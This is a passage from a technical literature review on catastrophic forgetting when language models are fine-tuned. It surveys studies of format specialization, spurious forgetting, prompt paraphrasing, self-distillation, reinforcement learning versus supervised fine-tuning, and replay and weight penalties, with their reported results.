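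Researchers in continual learning, where a model learns one task after another, routinely measure forgetting but seldom vary the prompt format, so their work provides little evidence on whether format matters. *LFPT5* (2021) sorts earlier methods into those that change the model's architecture, those that restrict changes to important weights and those that store old examples. *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners* (2022) trained T0, the version of T5 already fine-tuned on many prompted tasks, on a series of new tasks. It used replay, mixing a share of the stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data for each new one, so any retention can't be credited to the prompts alone.

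*Continual Prompt Tuning for Dialog State Tracking* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2022) varied the format but kept the model frozen. The task was to extract details such as a date or a city from conversations with 15 booking and information services, and training covered the services one after another. In the plain format, T5 wrote a list of the details' names and values. In the span-corruption format, the input contained a description of each detail followed by a sentinel token, and T5 filled in the value at each sentinel.

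With a separate soft prompt for each service, the span-corruption format raised accuracy from 29.6% to 48.1%. When each soft prompt was initialized from the previous one, the format raised accuracy from 41.8% to 57.6%. These gains are much larger than the benefit of adding a sentinel to T5's targets in *The Power of Scale*, perhaps because the inputs here also had gaps. But the plain format also lacked the descriptions, which probably helped too.

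Forgetting was zero in both formats because Zhu and colleagues never changed the model's weights and stored the soft prompt for each service. When they trained the weights, they used only the plain format. Accuracy on earlier services then fell by an average of 49.9 points, or by 3.2 points if training included 50 stored examples from each earlier service. Training the weights in the span-corruption format too, with the same descriptions in both, would have directly tested whether that format reduces forgetting in T5.

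*Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) compared two ways of teaching language models new facts, as instructions with answers or as plain text for further pretraining. The instructions preserved general abilities better, which seems to favour the format less like pretraining. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models trained on instructions got only slightly worse, while the others declined significantly. However, the instruction method mixed general instruction data in with the new facts, while the plain-text methods added such data only in a later stage. The paper suggests that this mixing, rather than the wording of the facts, protected the models.

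## Is the old ability erased, or only no longer triggered?

Early in fine-tuning, a model often keeps an old ability, but the usual prompt no longer triggers it. Longer training can erase the ability. Test scores may fall equally far in both cases, so researchers try to tell them apart by bringing the ability back without teaching it again.

### Format specialization

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned mT5-XXL, a multilingual version of T5 with 13 billion parameters, on RTE. Their template put the question "Is it true or false?" after each pair of sentences, and the model had to answer "True" or "False". They then tested the model on trivia questions, with one solved example in each prompt. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, 90% of its trivia answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it gave one of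 these answers to more than 99% of prompts asking for a German translation.

Wang and colleagues call this format specialization. The model learns the format of the answers in its training data, then uses that format whatever the prompt asks for. Their fine-tuning was prompt-based, although they did not set out to imitate span corruption.

The answer format largely determined which scores collapsed. After training on RTE, the model's accuracy rose on CB, another implication task, and stayed at chance on WiC, the word-sense task. Both use answers like RTE's. Its scores on six tasks with other kinds of answer fell to almost zero. When Wang and colleagues trained it on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D, it scored zero on CB and WiC too. On trivia, the model scored 17.6% before fine-tuning, 0.2% after training on RTE alone, and 15.8% after training on a mixture of RTE and English-to-French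 translation.

To find out when the model learns the format, they shuffled RTE's labels at random. The answers were still "True" or "False" but no longer depended on the sentences, so the data could teach little except the format. They compared the gradient on the real labels, $g$, with the gradient on the shuffled labels, $g_{\text{format}}$, for the same inputs:

$$\cos(g,g_{\text{format}})=\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{format}}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{format}}\rVert}$$

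The cosine similarity between the two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was close to 1 at the start, so the first updates taught the model almost only the format. After 400 steps it had dropped to about 0.2, and by then nearly all the model's trivia answers were "True" or "False".

The usual loss over the whole vocabulary encourages format specialization, because every training example lowers the probability of every word except the correct answer. PET's loss, which compares only the label words, might cause less specialization, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

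### Putting the format in a removable prompt

The proposed remedy, ProMoT, has two stages. The first freezes the model and trains a soft prompt of 100 vectors on the new task. Fine-tuning teaches the format first, so the soft prompt should learn the format but be too small to learn everything else about the task. The second stage freezes the soft prompt, keeps it in front of every input and trains the model's weights. Training then pushes the weights less toward learning the format, because the soft prompt already produces answers in that format. The developer removes the soft prompt when using the model for tasks with other formats.

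The table shows mT5-XXL's scores after training on RTE. For every task except RTE, the test prompt contained one solved example. RTE and CB are scored by accuracy, trivia by exact matches, and summaries and translations by overlap with reference texts.

| Training | RTE | CB | Trivia | News summaries | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 46.4 | 17.6 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1 | 73.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
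| Ordinary, with a solved example in every input | 91.0 | 78.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ProMoT | 92.8 | 66.1 | 17.6 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| ProMoT, with a solved example in every input | 93.9 | 83.9 | 17.8 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

With ProMoT, the model learned RTE slightly better than with ordinary fine-tuning and kept its trivia score. Its summarization also improved a little, although RTE contains no summaries.

For the third row, Wang and colleagues tested whether a prompt in ordinary language could replace the soft prompt. They put a solved example in front of every training input, and the model still lost its other abilities. A fixed prompt of random vectors didn't help either, and neither did training the soft prompt and the weights together. Including a prompt during fine-tuning therefore isn't enough to protect the model. The prompt apparently must already produce the right format before the weights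 start to change.

By that reasoning, a hand-written template should help if the pretrained model already responds to it with the right kind of answer. A template that closely matches pretraining might be better than a solved example at getting that kind of answer, but this experiment did not include such a template.

ProMoT's protection was also incomplete. After mT5-XXL was trained with ProMoT on English-to-French translation, its trivia score fell from 17.6 to 13.6 and its news summary score from 6.4 to 1.5, while its English-to-German score rose from 4.0 to 15.5. Wang and colleagues repeated the translation experiment with PaLM 8B, a Google model that predicts the next word. Its average score on eight other tasks fell from 26.1 to 17.8 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 22.4 with ProMoT, which prevented a little over half of the loss.

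### Inferring the wrong task

Format specialization may be part of a broader problem. A language model has to work out from the prompt which task to do, and fine-tuning can make it favour the new task. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed this task-inference hypothesis in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. One way to write the idea is to treat the task, $T$, as something the model infers from the input, $x$, before giving an answer, $y$:

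$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_T P(T\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,T)$$

Suppose a model recognizes a trivia question as trivia with probability 0.9 and, when it does, answers correctly with probability 0.8. If it is never right when it infers another task, its overall accuracy is 0.72. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of recognizing the task to 0.1, overall accuracy falls to 0.08, even though the model is as good at trivia as before. A prompt that makes the task clearer could restore the ability without changing the weights. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kotha and colleagues as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

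In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the inferred task in the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. They gave the model a prompt whose examples had shuffled answers, then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct examples. If this made the right answer more probable, the head carried information about the task. Adding up the average outputs of the ten most influential heads gives a function vector, which represents the task.

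Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on several series of tasks. They concluded from changes in the models' function vectors that forgetting happens mainly because inputs activate the wrong function, while the old functions survive. Some scores also fell and rose again. In one series, Llama 2 7B's score on counting objects dropped to 67% of its original value after the second task but reached 122% two tasks later, although counting was not one of the training tasks.

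In-context learning declined more than zero-shot performance. After a series of classification tasks, Llama 2 7B's average score on four general tests fell from 42.2 to 37.7 without examples in the prompt, and from 46.6 to 27.0 with five examples. Adding examples, which had raised the original model's score, lowered the fine-tuned model's score.

### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* provides stronger evidence that knowledge can survive a sharp drop in test scores. The model first trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with facts such as their birthdays and employers, and learned to answer questions about them. Because the people were invented, the model could have learned about them only from the training data. It then trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from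 nearly 100% to about 10%.

The experiment checked whether the facts were still there by training the model for one pass on half of the old questions and testing it on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so this training could restore the model's ability to answer such questions but could not supply the facts being tested. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when this recovery training started after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and to 96% when it started at the end. The paper calls such a drop spurious forgetting, because performance falls while the underlying knowledge remains.

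Palit and colleagues explain how so many facts can disappear at once. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented people whose facts had different sets of possible answers, such as different cities, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second group's set. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The fine-tuning data never included the old facts, so the recovery must have come from knowledge still in the model.

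They split the change in the model's scores for the possible answers to an old question, $a$, into two parts:

$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change over the old questions of the same kind, and $v_a(t)$ is the remaining change for this question. Suppose the right answer, "Boston", has a score of 5. "Denver", from the same set of cities, has 3, and "Chicago", from the other set, has 2. If fine-tuning adds 4 to every city in Chicago's set, "Chicago" now has the highest score, 6. But "Boston" still scores higher than "Denver", so subtracting the common shift restores the right answer.

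When Palit and colleagues subtracted $c(t)$ from their model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. A common shift towards the new answers might also contribute to frequency shock.

They found a similar effect in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they computed the change since the start of fine-tuning and removed its strongest direction. This restored most of the facts that the model had stopped recalling, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than an unedited one with the same accuracy on new facts.

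### Losses that did not recover

Whether an ability survives depends partly on how long fine-tuning lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representations still distinguished coherent French sentences from shuffled ones and began to lose that distinction only after about 100 steps. Adding French back to the training data before this change restored the language immediately, but relearning was much harder afterwards. The pattern was the same with English and Turkish.

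In the same way, fine-tuning can suppress unsafe behaviour without removing the representations that support it, so the behaviour may return.

Luo and colleagues also measured how the learning rate, $\eta$, affects the two kinds of loss in models trained on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning left out some of the grammar's rules. The time the models took to stop using these rules was proportional to $1/\eta$, while the time they took to lose their representations of the rules was proportional to $1/\eta^2$.

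The difference comes from how the steps add up. With Adam, each step moves a weight by about $\eta$, so $t$ steps in a consistent direction move it by about $\eta t$. Steps in random directions partly cancel and move it by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Training on the new data consistently pushes the model to stop using the old rules, while the representations fade through random movement, which is slower.

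If a developer cuts the learning rate to a third, suppression takes three times as many steps and erasure nine times as many. A lower rate should therefore leave more of the old ability intact by the time the model has adapted to the new data. Penalizing movement from the original weights also delayed or prevented erasure, but the models stopped using the old rules just as quickly. Luo and colleagues only sometimes saw a similar separation between suppression and erasure in larger code-writing models.

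An ability may still be in the model even if it doesn't come back by itself. Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo on real products and their manufacturers. The model's recall of old facts kept falling even after it had learned every new one. But removing the strongest direction from each weight update brought most of the old facts back. The researchers suggest the shift persisted because it remained useful, since the kind of product gives a clue to its manufacturer. The slower decline, caused by changes specific to each fact, remained after the edit.

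A spurious loss can still be hard to prevent. In the experiment with invented people, ordinary fine-tuning left the model with 11% accuracy on the old questions. Freezing its lower layers raised this to at most 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%, and mixing in 50% raised it to 81%, still below the 96% that recovery training reached.

*Spurious Forgetting* also trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight real tasks in turn, and some of the losses lasted:

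| Task | Just after learning it | Lowest score later | After all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial statements | 71.3% | 0.0% | 56.4% |
| Science questions | 59.3% | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| One of two arithmetic tasks | 65.3% | 21.3% | 27.2% |

Accuracy on the financial task recovered from zero to 62.4% after the model trained on just one more task. The science score never recovered, ending between 23.9% and 25.0% in every version of the experiment, including those that froze up to six layers. Freezing six layers did preserve performance on the arithmetic task, which ended at 70.4%. In a separate test, the same model learned ten batches of 1,000 facts, and its accuracy on the first batch fell from 99.8% to 21.2% with almost no rebound. The paper reports no training to recover the science ability or these facts, so they may have been either erased or only hidden.

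Restoring a score doesn't always show whether the old ability was erased, either. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attached a small network to fine-tuned models. The network corrects the models' internal vectors when a prompt falls outside the new task. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on general tests and kept 99.5% of their performance on the new tasks. But *HyperRepair* developed the repairs using labelled examples of general tasks, so the added network may have supplied some of the ability. Training on half of the questions about invented people could not have done this.

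## Does training on text the model already finds likely reduce forgetting?

A model often forgets less when it is trained on text it already finds likely, sometimes even when it learns the new task just as well. But there are exceptions, and in some experiments the model forgets less only because it learns less of the new task.

Chat models are trained further after pretraining, so a format that imitates pretraining may no longer be the most familiar one to them. The model's average loss on the answer to a prompt, taken before fine-tuning, measures familiarity more directly. A developer can lower this loss by rewording either the prompt or the answer.

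### Rewording the prompt

In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the prompt on Llama 2 and Qwen3 models. They fine-tuned each model on one task, then on a second task using either its original instruction or one of 20 paraphrases of similar length and meaning. They then tested every resulting model on the first task and on tasks it had not trained on. The 15 pairs of training tasks, each with eight unseen tasks, made 120 task sequences.

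Scores on the new task hardly depended on the paraphrase, but scores on other tasks varied widely. In one sequence, the new task was to summarize product reviews. After training with "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review", Llama 2 scored 65% lower on the earlier task than after training with the original instruction. With "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review", it scored 91% higher. (These are relative changes, which can be large when the original score is low.)

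Paraphrases that caused less forgetting also tended to give better scores on unseen tasks. Shi and colleagues compared ten measures for identifying these paraphrases in advance, including the prompt's length, its readability and the model's accuracy with it. The model's loss on the correct answers before training was the best predictor. A lower loss generally meant better scores on other tasks afterwards, as expected from Prashant and colleagues' upper limit on forgetting, which is lower when the loss is lower.

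Shi and colleagues based their method, State-Adaptive Prompt Optimization (SAPO), on this correlation. Before each new task, another language model writes 20 paraphrases of the instruction. The developer measures the model's loss with each paraphrase on a sample of the training data, then trains with the one that gives the lowest loss. Shi and colleagues added SAPO to existing methods for learning tasks one after another, including replay and elastic weight consolidation. They measured the average change in scores on earlier tasks each time the model learned a new one. SAPO improved this figure in 44 of 48 comparisons, but only by about 0.8 points on average. The largest improvement was 3.4 points, which reduced the average drop per new task from 7.5 points to about 4.

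Choosing the paraphrase with the highest loss made forgetting worse in all eight comparisons. This is better evidence than the correlation, because it shows that SAPO's gains don't come just from replacing poor original instructions.

These experiments measured forgetting of tasks the model had recently learned through fine-tuning, and abilities from pretraining may respond differently. SAPO also uses the chosen paraphrase when testing the model, so some of its gains may come from better test prompts. The experiment with 20 paraphrases avoids this problem because it always tested the earlier task with the original instruction. All the candidates were ordinary instructions, so the experiments didn't test whether a format closer to pretraining would work even better.

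### Letting the model write its own answers

People or other models usually write the answers in a fine-tuning dataset, and their wording may be unlike anything the model would produce. Self-distillation instead trains the model on its own output. This alone can't teach the model new facts, so the developer first puts the correct answer in the prompt and has the model respond in its own wording. The developer then trains the model to give the same response without the answer in the prompt.

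*MIXSD* builds each response from two versions of the same model's predictions. One version sees the prompt with the new fact, $x^+$, and the other sees only the ordinary prompt, $x$. At each position, the method picks a version at random and samples the next token from it. With $p_0$ for the model's probabilities before fine-tuning, the rule is

$$y_t\sim\begin{cases}p_0(\cdot\mid x^+,y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } 1-\lambda\\ p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } \lambda\end{cases}$$

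Suppose the fact is that an invented person works for an invented company. Either version can generate "works for", but only the version given the fact is likely to generate the company's name. The other version will sometimes generate a wrong name, so a high $\lambda$ makes the fact harder to learn.

The experiment taught three Qwen3 models such facts, then tested the models on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of new facts recalled, followed by the average score on five general tests.

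| Training answers | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 / 56.5 | 0 / 82.6 | 0 / 72.2 |
| Standard answers | 99 / 14.3 | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 46.1 |
| Model's own, $\lambda=0$ | 96 / 8.6 | 99 / 76.4 | 100 / 66.7 |
| Model's own, $\lambda=0.3$ | 100 / 39.9 | 94 / 74.3 | 99 / 70.0 |
| Model's own, $\lambda=0.7$ | 71 / 36.1 | 85 / 79.9 | 73 / 70.8 |

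With $\lambda=0$, the two larger models recalled almost as many new facts as with standard answers and kept far more of their general ability. The smallest model kept even less of its general ability than with standard answers, so writing its own answers did not protect it unless some tokens came from the version that had not seen the fact.

In the standard answers, 27% to 42% of the tokens had a loss above 8, meaning the model gave them a probability below about 1 in 3,000. With $\lambda=0.3$, this share fell to 4% to 8%. Yet the new answers still contained most of the distinct unlikely tokens from the standard ones, such as invented names. The method therefore seems to remove surprising wording while keeping most of the surprising content.

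On a second dataset, which taught unfamiliar arithmetic operations, the four-billion-parameter model learned more from its own answers than from standard ones, and forgot less. It scored 89.1% on the new operations after training on its own answers with $\lambda=0.3$, and 72.6% after training on standard answers. Its accuracy at inferring other, simple operations from ten examples in the prompt fell from 78.2% to 67.8% after training on its own answers, and to 1.4% after training on standard answers.

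The errors suggest that training on standard answers caused something like format specialization. After the smallest model was trained on a larger set of invented facts, 50.7% of its errors on a general knowledge test involved invented names from the training data. Another 48.0% were short, formulaic answers without reasoning, and only 0.4% were coherent attempts that reached the wrong answer. Training on the model's own wording may therefore work partly by preventing the suppression of old abilities, rather than their erasure.

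Having a model rewrite the training answers doesn't always help. *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on five subject areas. When trained on their own rewritten answers instead of the originals, two models had lower average scores on a test of open-ended questions, by 1.2 and 0.7 points, and the third scored 2.1 points higher. Accuracy in the new subjects changed by less than a point.

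In three subjects, Li and colleagues also trained one of the models on answers that a different model produced by merging the original and rewritten versions. The trained model's open-ended score was 5 to 5.5 points higher than when it was trained on its own rewritten answers. Other models were used to select the best merged answers, so answer quality may matter as well as familiarity.

### Staying close to the original model

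Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text. The model generates several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The training is on-policy if the answers come from the current version of the model.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared on-policy reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed answers. They taught a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model mathematics, chemistry and software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting, especially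 after training on mathematics.

They found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task's prompts had moved from those of the original model:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the fine-tuned model. Calculating $D$ requires no data from earlier tasks, so it is practical when a model has too many earlier abilities to test.

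To study the relationship more closely, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then trained it further on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. $D$ accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34–58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, $D$ accounted for 71%.

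In the digit task, any even digit counts as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so there are many ways to be right. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.60, "8" 0.15, "0" 0.05 and the odd digits 0.20 in total. Supervised training might use "0" as the answer for every even digit. Once the network always gives that answer, its divergence from the original is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)=-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$$

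The network could instead drop the odd digits and scale up the even ones in proportion. It would still always be right, but the divergence would be only $-\ln(0.60+0.15+0.05)\approx 0.22$. (This example reverses the direction of the divergence, since the other direction is infinite when a probability falls to zero.)

The 3.0 is also the loss on the answer "0" before training. If training makes a model certain to give a fixed answer, its divergence from the original model equals the initial loss on that answer. This connects SAPO's choice of prompts with low loss to the divergence in *RL's Razor*.

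Training a model only on the correct answers among those it generates leads to a solution closer to the original model, because it preserves the original proportions among correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution closest to the original model.

They then separated the effect of this distance from the choice of algorithm. For the digit task, they calculated which correct answers stay closest to the original predictions and trained a network on those answers with supervised learning. It forgot less than the network trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and retention as reinforcement learning.

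Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, but a test on the chemistry task showed that this was not the main reason it caused less forgetting. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, generated afresh during training, preserved about as much as full reinforcement learning. A method that used fixed correct answers and another model's wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

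Shenfeld and colleagues don't explain why a large shift on the new task damages earlier abilities. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting divergence on the new task's prompts prevents forgetting only if those prompts are similar enough to earlier ones. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives that a mismatch between the model and the source of its training targets leads to extra forgetting, but the derivation assumes that divergence and forgetting are linked.

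Training on text the model found likely at the start may also prevent less forgetting than training on text it generates as it learns. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), supervised training on answers the model generated before training caused significantly more forgetting than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain on the new task.

### Does likely text simply teach less?

Likely answers have a low loss, so training on them may preserve old abilities only because it gives the model little to learn. For example, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand was 78.0% after training on both sets, but 95.8% after training on the familiar questions alone.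 In the second case, it learned to answer in the right format but gained no new facts.

However, the model could also learn the new facts without forgetting so much. Kaplan and colleagues first trained it for one pass on the familiar questions and saved a copy. They then trained it on both sets, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,p)$$

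The paper calls this self-distillation too, although the model doesn't write new answers. Standard training lowered accuracy on the other known facts by about 15 points from its peak, while training with the penalty lowered it by about 2. With the penalty, the model's recall of the new facts was within 1.5 points of its recall with standard training. Penalties on changes to the weights did not protect known facts nearly as well.

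Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a case where retention did come from learning less. They taught models about news events from after the models' original training, using the same learning rate and number of passes for each method.

In on-policy self-distillation, the model generates an answer, and a copy of the model that has been given the correct answer supplies the target probabilities for each token. Zhu and colleagues' method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation, also uses the copy's probabilities, but along the correct answer rather than the generated one. Each cell below gives accuracy on the news questions, followed by the average on five general tests.

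| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 / 64.4 | 1.0 / 62.0 | 0.3 / 66.0 |
| Standard | 36.8 / 57.4 | 35.5 / 54.7 | 48.3 / 60.5 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 10.3 / 59.7 | 7.8 / 57.6 | 5.8 / 65.1 |
| Gold-Conditioned Distillation | 38.0 / 57.9 | 38.8 / 54.4 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

On-policy self-distillation preserved general ability best but taught the models very little, probably because they knew almost nothing about the news and so generated mostly wrong answers. Gold-Conditioned Distillation taught them about as much as standard training, but its effect on retention was much smaller, between −0.3 and +1.4 points.

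Zhu and colleagues also tried penalizing divergence from the original model. A weak penalty had little effect, and stronger ones substantially reduced learning. Kaplan and colleagues may have avoided this because their saved copy had already learned the question format, so the penalty did not interfere with learning it.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran the most closely matched comparison in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*. They taught a Qwen model that handles images and text to reassemble pictures cut into nine pieces, which it could not do at all before. The training answers included reasoning written either by GPT-4o or by a copy of the Qwen model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning. The original model generally assigned a higher probability to the copy's reasoning than to GPT-4o's. Of the copy's solutions, they kept only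 the correct ones, and they used the same training settings for both sources, including the learning rate. They ran a similar comparison on mathematics with a language model.

| Training | Puzzles (3B model) | Locating objects in images (3B) | New mathematics problems (7B) | Following instructions (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 88.8% | 32.1% | 80.6% |
| Answers only | 53.0% | 6.1% | 30.3% | 57.2% |
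| GPT-4o's reasoning | 70.0% | 74.2% | 45.0% | 64.4% |
| Model's own reasoning | 70.0% | 84.6% | 53.4% | 80.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 80.5% |

The model learned the puzzles equally well from its own reasoning and from GPT-4o's, but it kept more of its ability to locate objects after training on its own. Training on its own reasoning took 2,670 steps, compared with 4,100 for GPT-4o's, which might explain part of the difference. Both mathematics runs took 2,140 steps, and there the model learned more from its own reasoning and forgot less. The reduced forgetting in mathematics therefore can't be explained by the model learning less from text it already found likely.

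Zhang and colleagues took reasoning from a copy of the model that solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles and paired it with the correct answers. Training on this text gave about the same puzzle scores and retention as training on reasoning from the fully trained copy.

Their explanation relies on a symmetry in the kernel argument. To a first approximation, a training step on text A changes the log probability of text B by as much as a step on B changes that of A. If learning earlier material made a piece of reasoning more likely, then training on that reasoning should also make the earlier material more likely. But the model may find a text likely for other reasons, so a low loss on a text doesn't guarantee that training on it will have this effect.

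### When unlikely text does little harm

Another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues shows that unfamiliar text can cause very little forgetting. They made up places and taught the model which country each one belonged to. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With 10,000 places, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points after training on realistic names and by 2.1 after training on identifiers. With a million, it fell by 39 points for realistic names but still by no more than 4 for identifiers.

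They attribute the difference to overlap between the model's internal representations of the invented places and real cities. Partly random names produced intermediate levels of overlap and forgetting. A developer who looked only at how unusual the training data was would probably have expected the identifiers to cause more forgetting. But the answers were real country names in both cases, so the experiment varied how familiar the questions were and did not separately test the likelihood of the answers.

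### How much depends on the learning rate?

The learning rate could explain some of the differences in forgetting between methods. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) notes that some studies of forgetting use fixed settings or choose the learning rate only by performance on the new task. It cites work by Lin and colleagues in which smaller learning rates reduced the loss of general abilities while keeping new-task performance comparable. *Retaining by Doing* reports that a lower rate also reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the model could not reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

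Shenfeld and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing the best results across many settings. Zhang and colleagues instead use the same learning rate for both sources of reasoning in their puzzle experiment, but this may still favour one source if each has a different best rate. In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 and ten passes through the data for each task. Prashant and colleagues reduced forgetting by adjusting the rate without changing the training text, so a lower rate might also reduce the differences Shi and colleagues found between prompts.

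## Does continuing the pretraining task protect more than the prompt does?

Continuing the pretraining task during fine-tuning probably protects a model's existing capabilities more than a matching prompt does. Its measured effects are larger, but the two approaches were measured on different models and with different tests.

A matching prompt copies the form of the pretraining task but not its data. Fine-tuning a model to fill in "great" or "terrible" after thousands of film reviews doesn't train it to predict other words in other kinds of text. Replay adds that training by mixing earlier training data, or substitute text, into fine-tuning.

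### Adding a pretraining loss to a prompt

PET used a matching prompt and a pretraining loss together, because Schick and Schütze feared forgetting even with the prompt. Their loss was

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{MLM}},\qquad \alpha=0.0001$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss and $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the loss from masked language modelling. The second weight is tiny because the masked-language-modelling loss started out a few orders of magnitude larger. If it is 1,000 times larger, it contributes about a tenth as much to the total as the classification loss does.

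The text for this extra task came from unlabelled examples of the new task, such as restaurant reviews, already inside their template, rather than from RoBERTa's pretraining data. On this text, the model had to predict ordinary words that had been hidden, but never had to fill the template's own blank. Each batch had three unlabelled examples for every labelled one, which increased the training time for one model from 30 to 60 minutes.

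The extra loss helped a lot with ten labelled examples. With more examples it helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy, except on MNLI, where it always helped. But Schick and Schütze measured only accuracy on the new task. The extra text may have helped by making the model more familiar with restaurant reviews, or by stopping it from fitting a few examples too closely. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) add a similar loss to their prompt-based method, CP-Tuning, to reduce overfitting.

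In *ZeroPrompt*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a Chinese version of T5 on many tasks written as prompts, then tested it on tasks it had not trained on. Adding a masked-language-modelling loss raised the average zero-shot score on 56 test tasks from 46.2 to 47.4 (1.3 points before rounding), a gain they attribute to less forgetting. Three keyword-extraction tasks account for nearly half of it. Since the training was meant to improve zero-shot performance, the higher score could come from better learning, better retention or both.

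### A substitute when the pretraining data is unavailable

Developers often can't replay the pretraining data, because the company that trained the model hasn't released it. *Recall and Learn* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2020) replaces the pretraining loss with a penalty on distance from the original weights.

Their derivation assumes that pretraining ended at a minimum of its loss, with weights $\theta^*$. The slope there is zero, so for small changes the rise in the loss depends on its curvature, $H$:

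$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta)\approx L_{\text{pre}}(\theta^*)+\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta^*)$$

Elastic weight consolidation simplifies this by giving each weight its own curvature and ignoring interactions between weights. Estimating those curvatures requires pretraining data, so Chen and colleagues give every weight the same curvature. This turns the last term into the penalty that Utama and colleagues later used to reduce RoBERTa's reliance on a shortcut.

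Treating all weights alike ignores how much each one affects the pretraining loss. If one weight has a curvature of 4 and another has a curvature of 0.01, moving the first by 0.1 raises the pretraining loss by 0.02, while moving the second by the same amount raises it by only 0.00005. The penalty penalizes both moves equally, so it restricts some harmless changes and allows some damaging ones.

The penalty fades as the new task's share of the loss grows. At training step $t$, that share is

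$$\lambda(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $t_0$ is the step at which the task and the penalty have equal shares, and $k$ sets how quickly the shares change. The method also applies the penalty separately from Adam's rescaling of the gradients. Otherwise, weights with large gradients would receive a smaller penalty than the rest.

The method raised the smaller BERT model's average score on eight language tasks from 83.2 to 84.3, with most of the gain on tasks with fewer than 10,000 examples. It also worked when fine-tuning started from random weights, because the penalty first pulled them towards the pretrained values.

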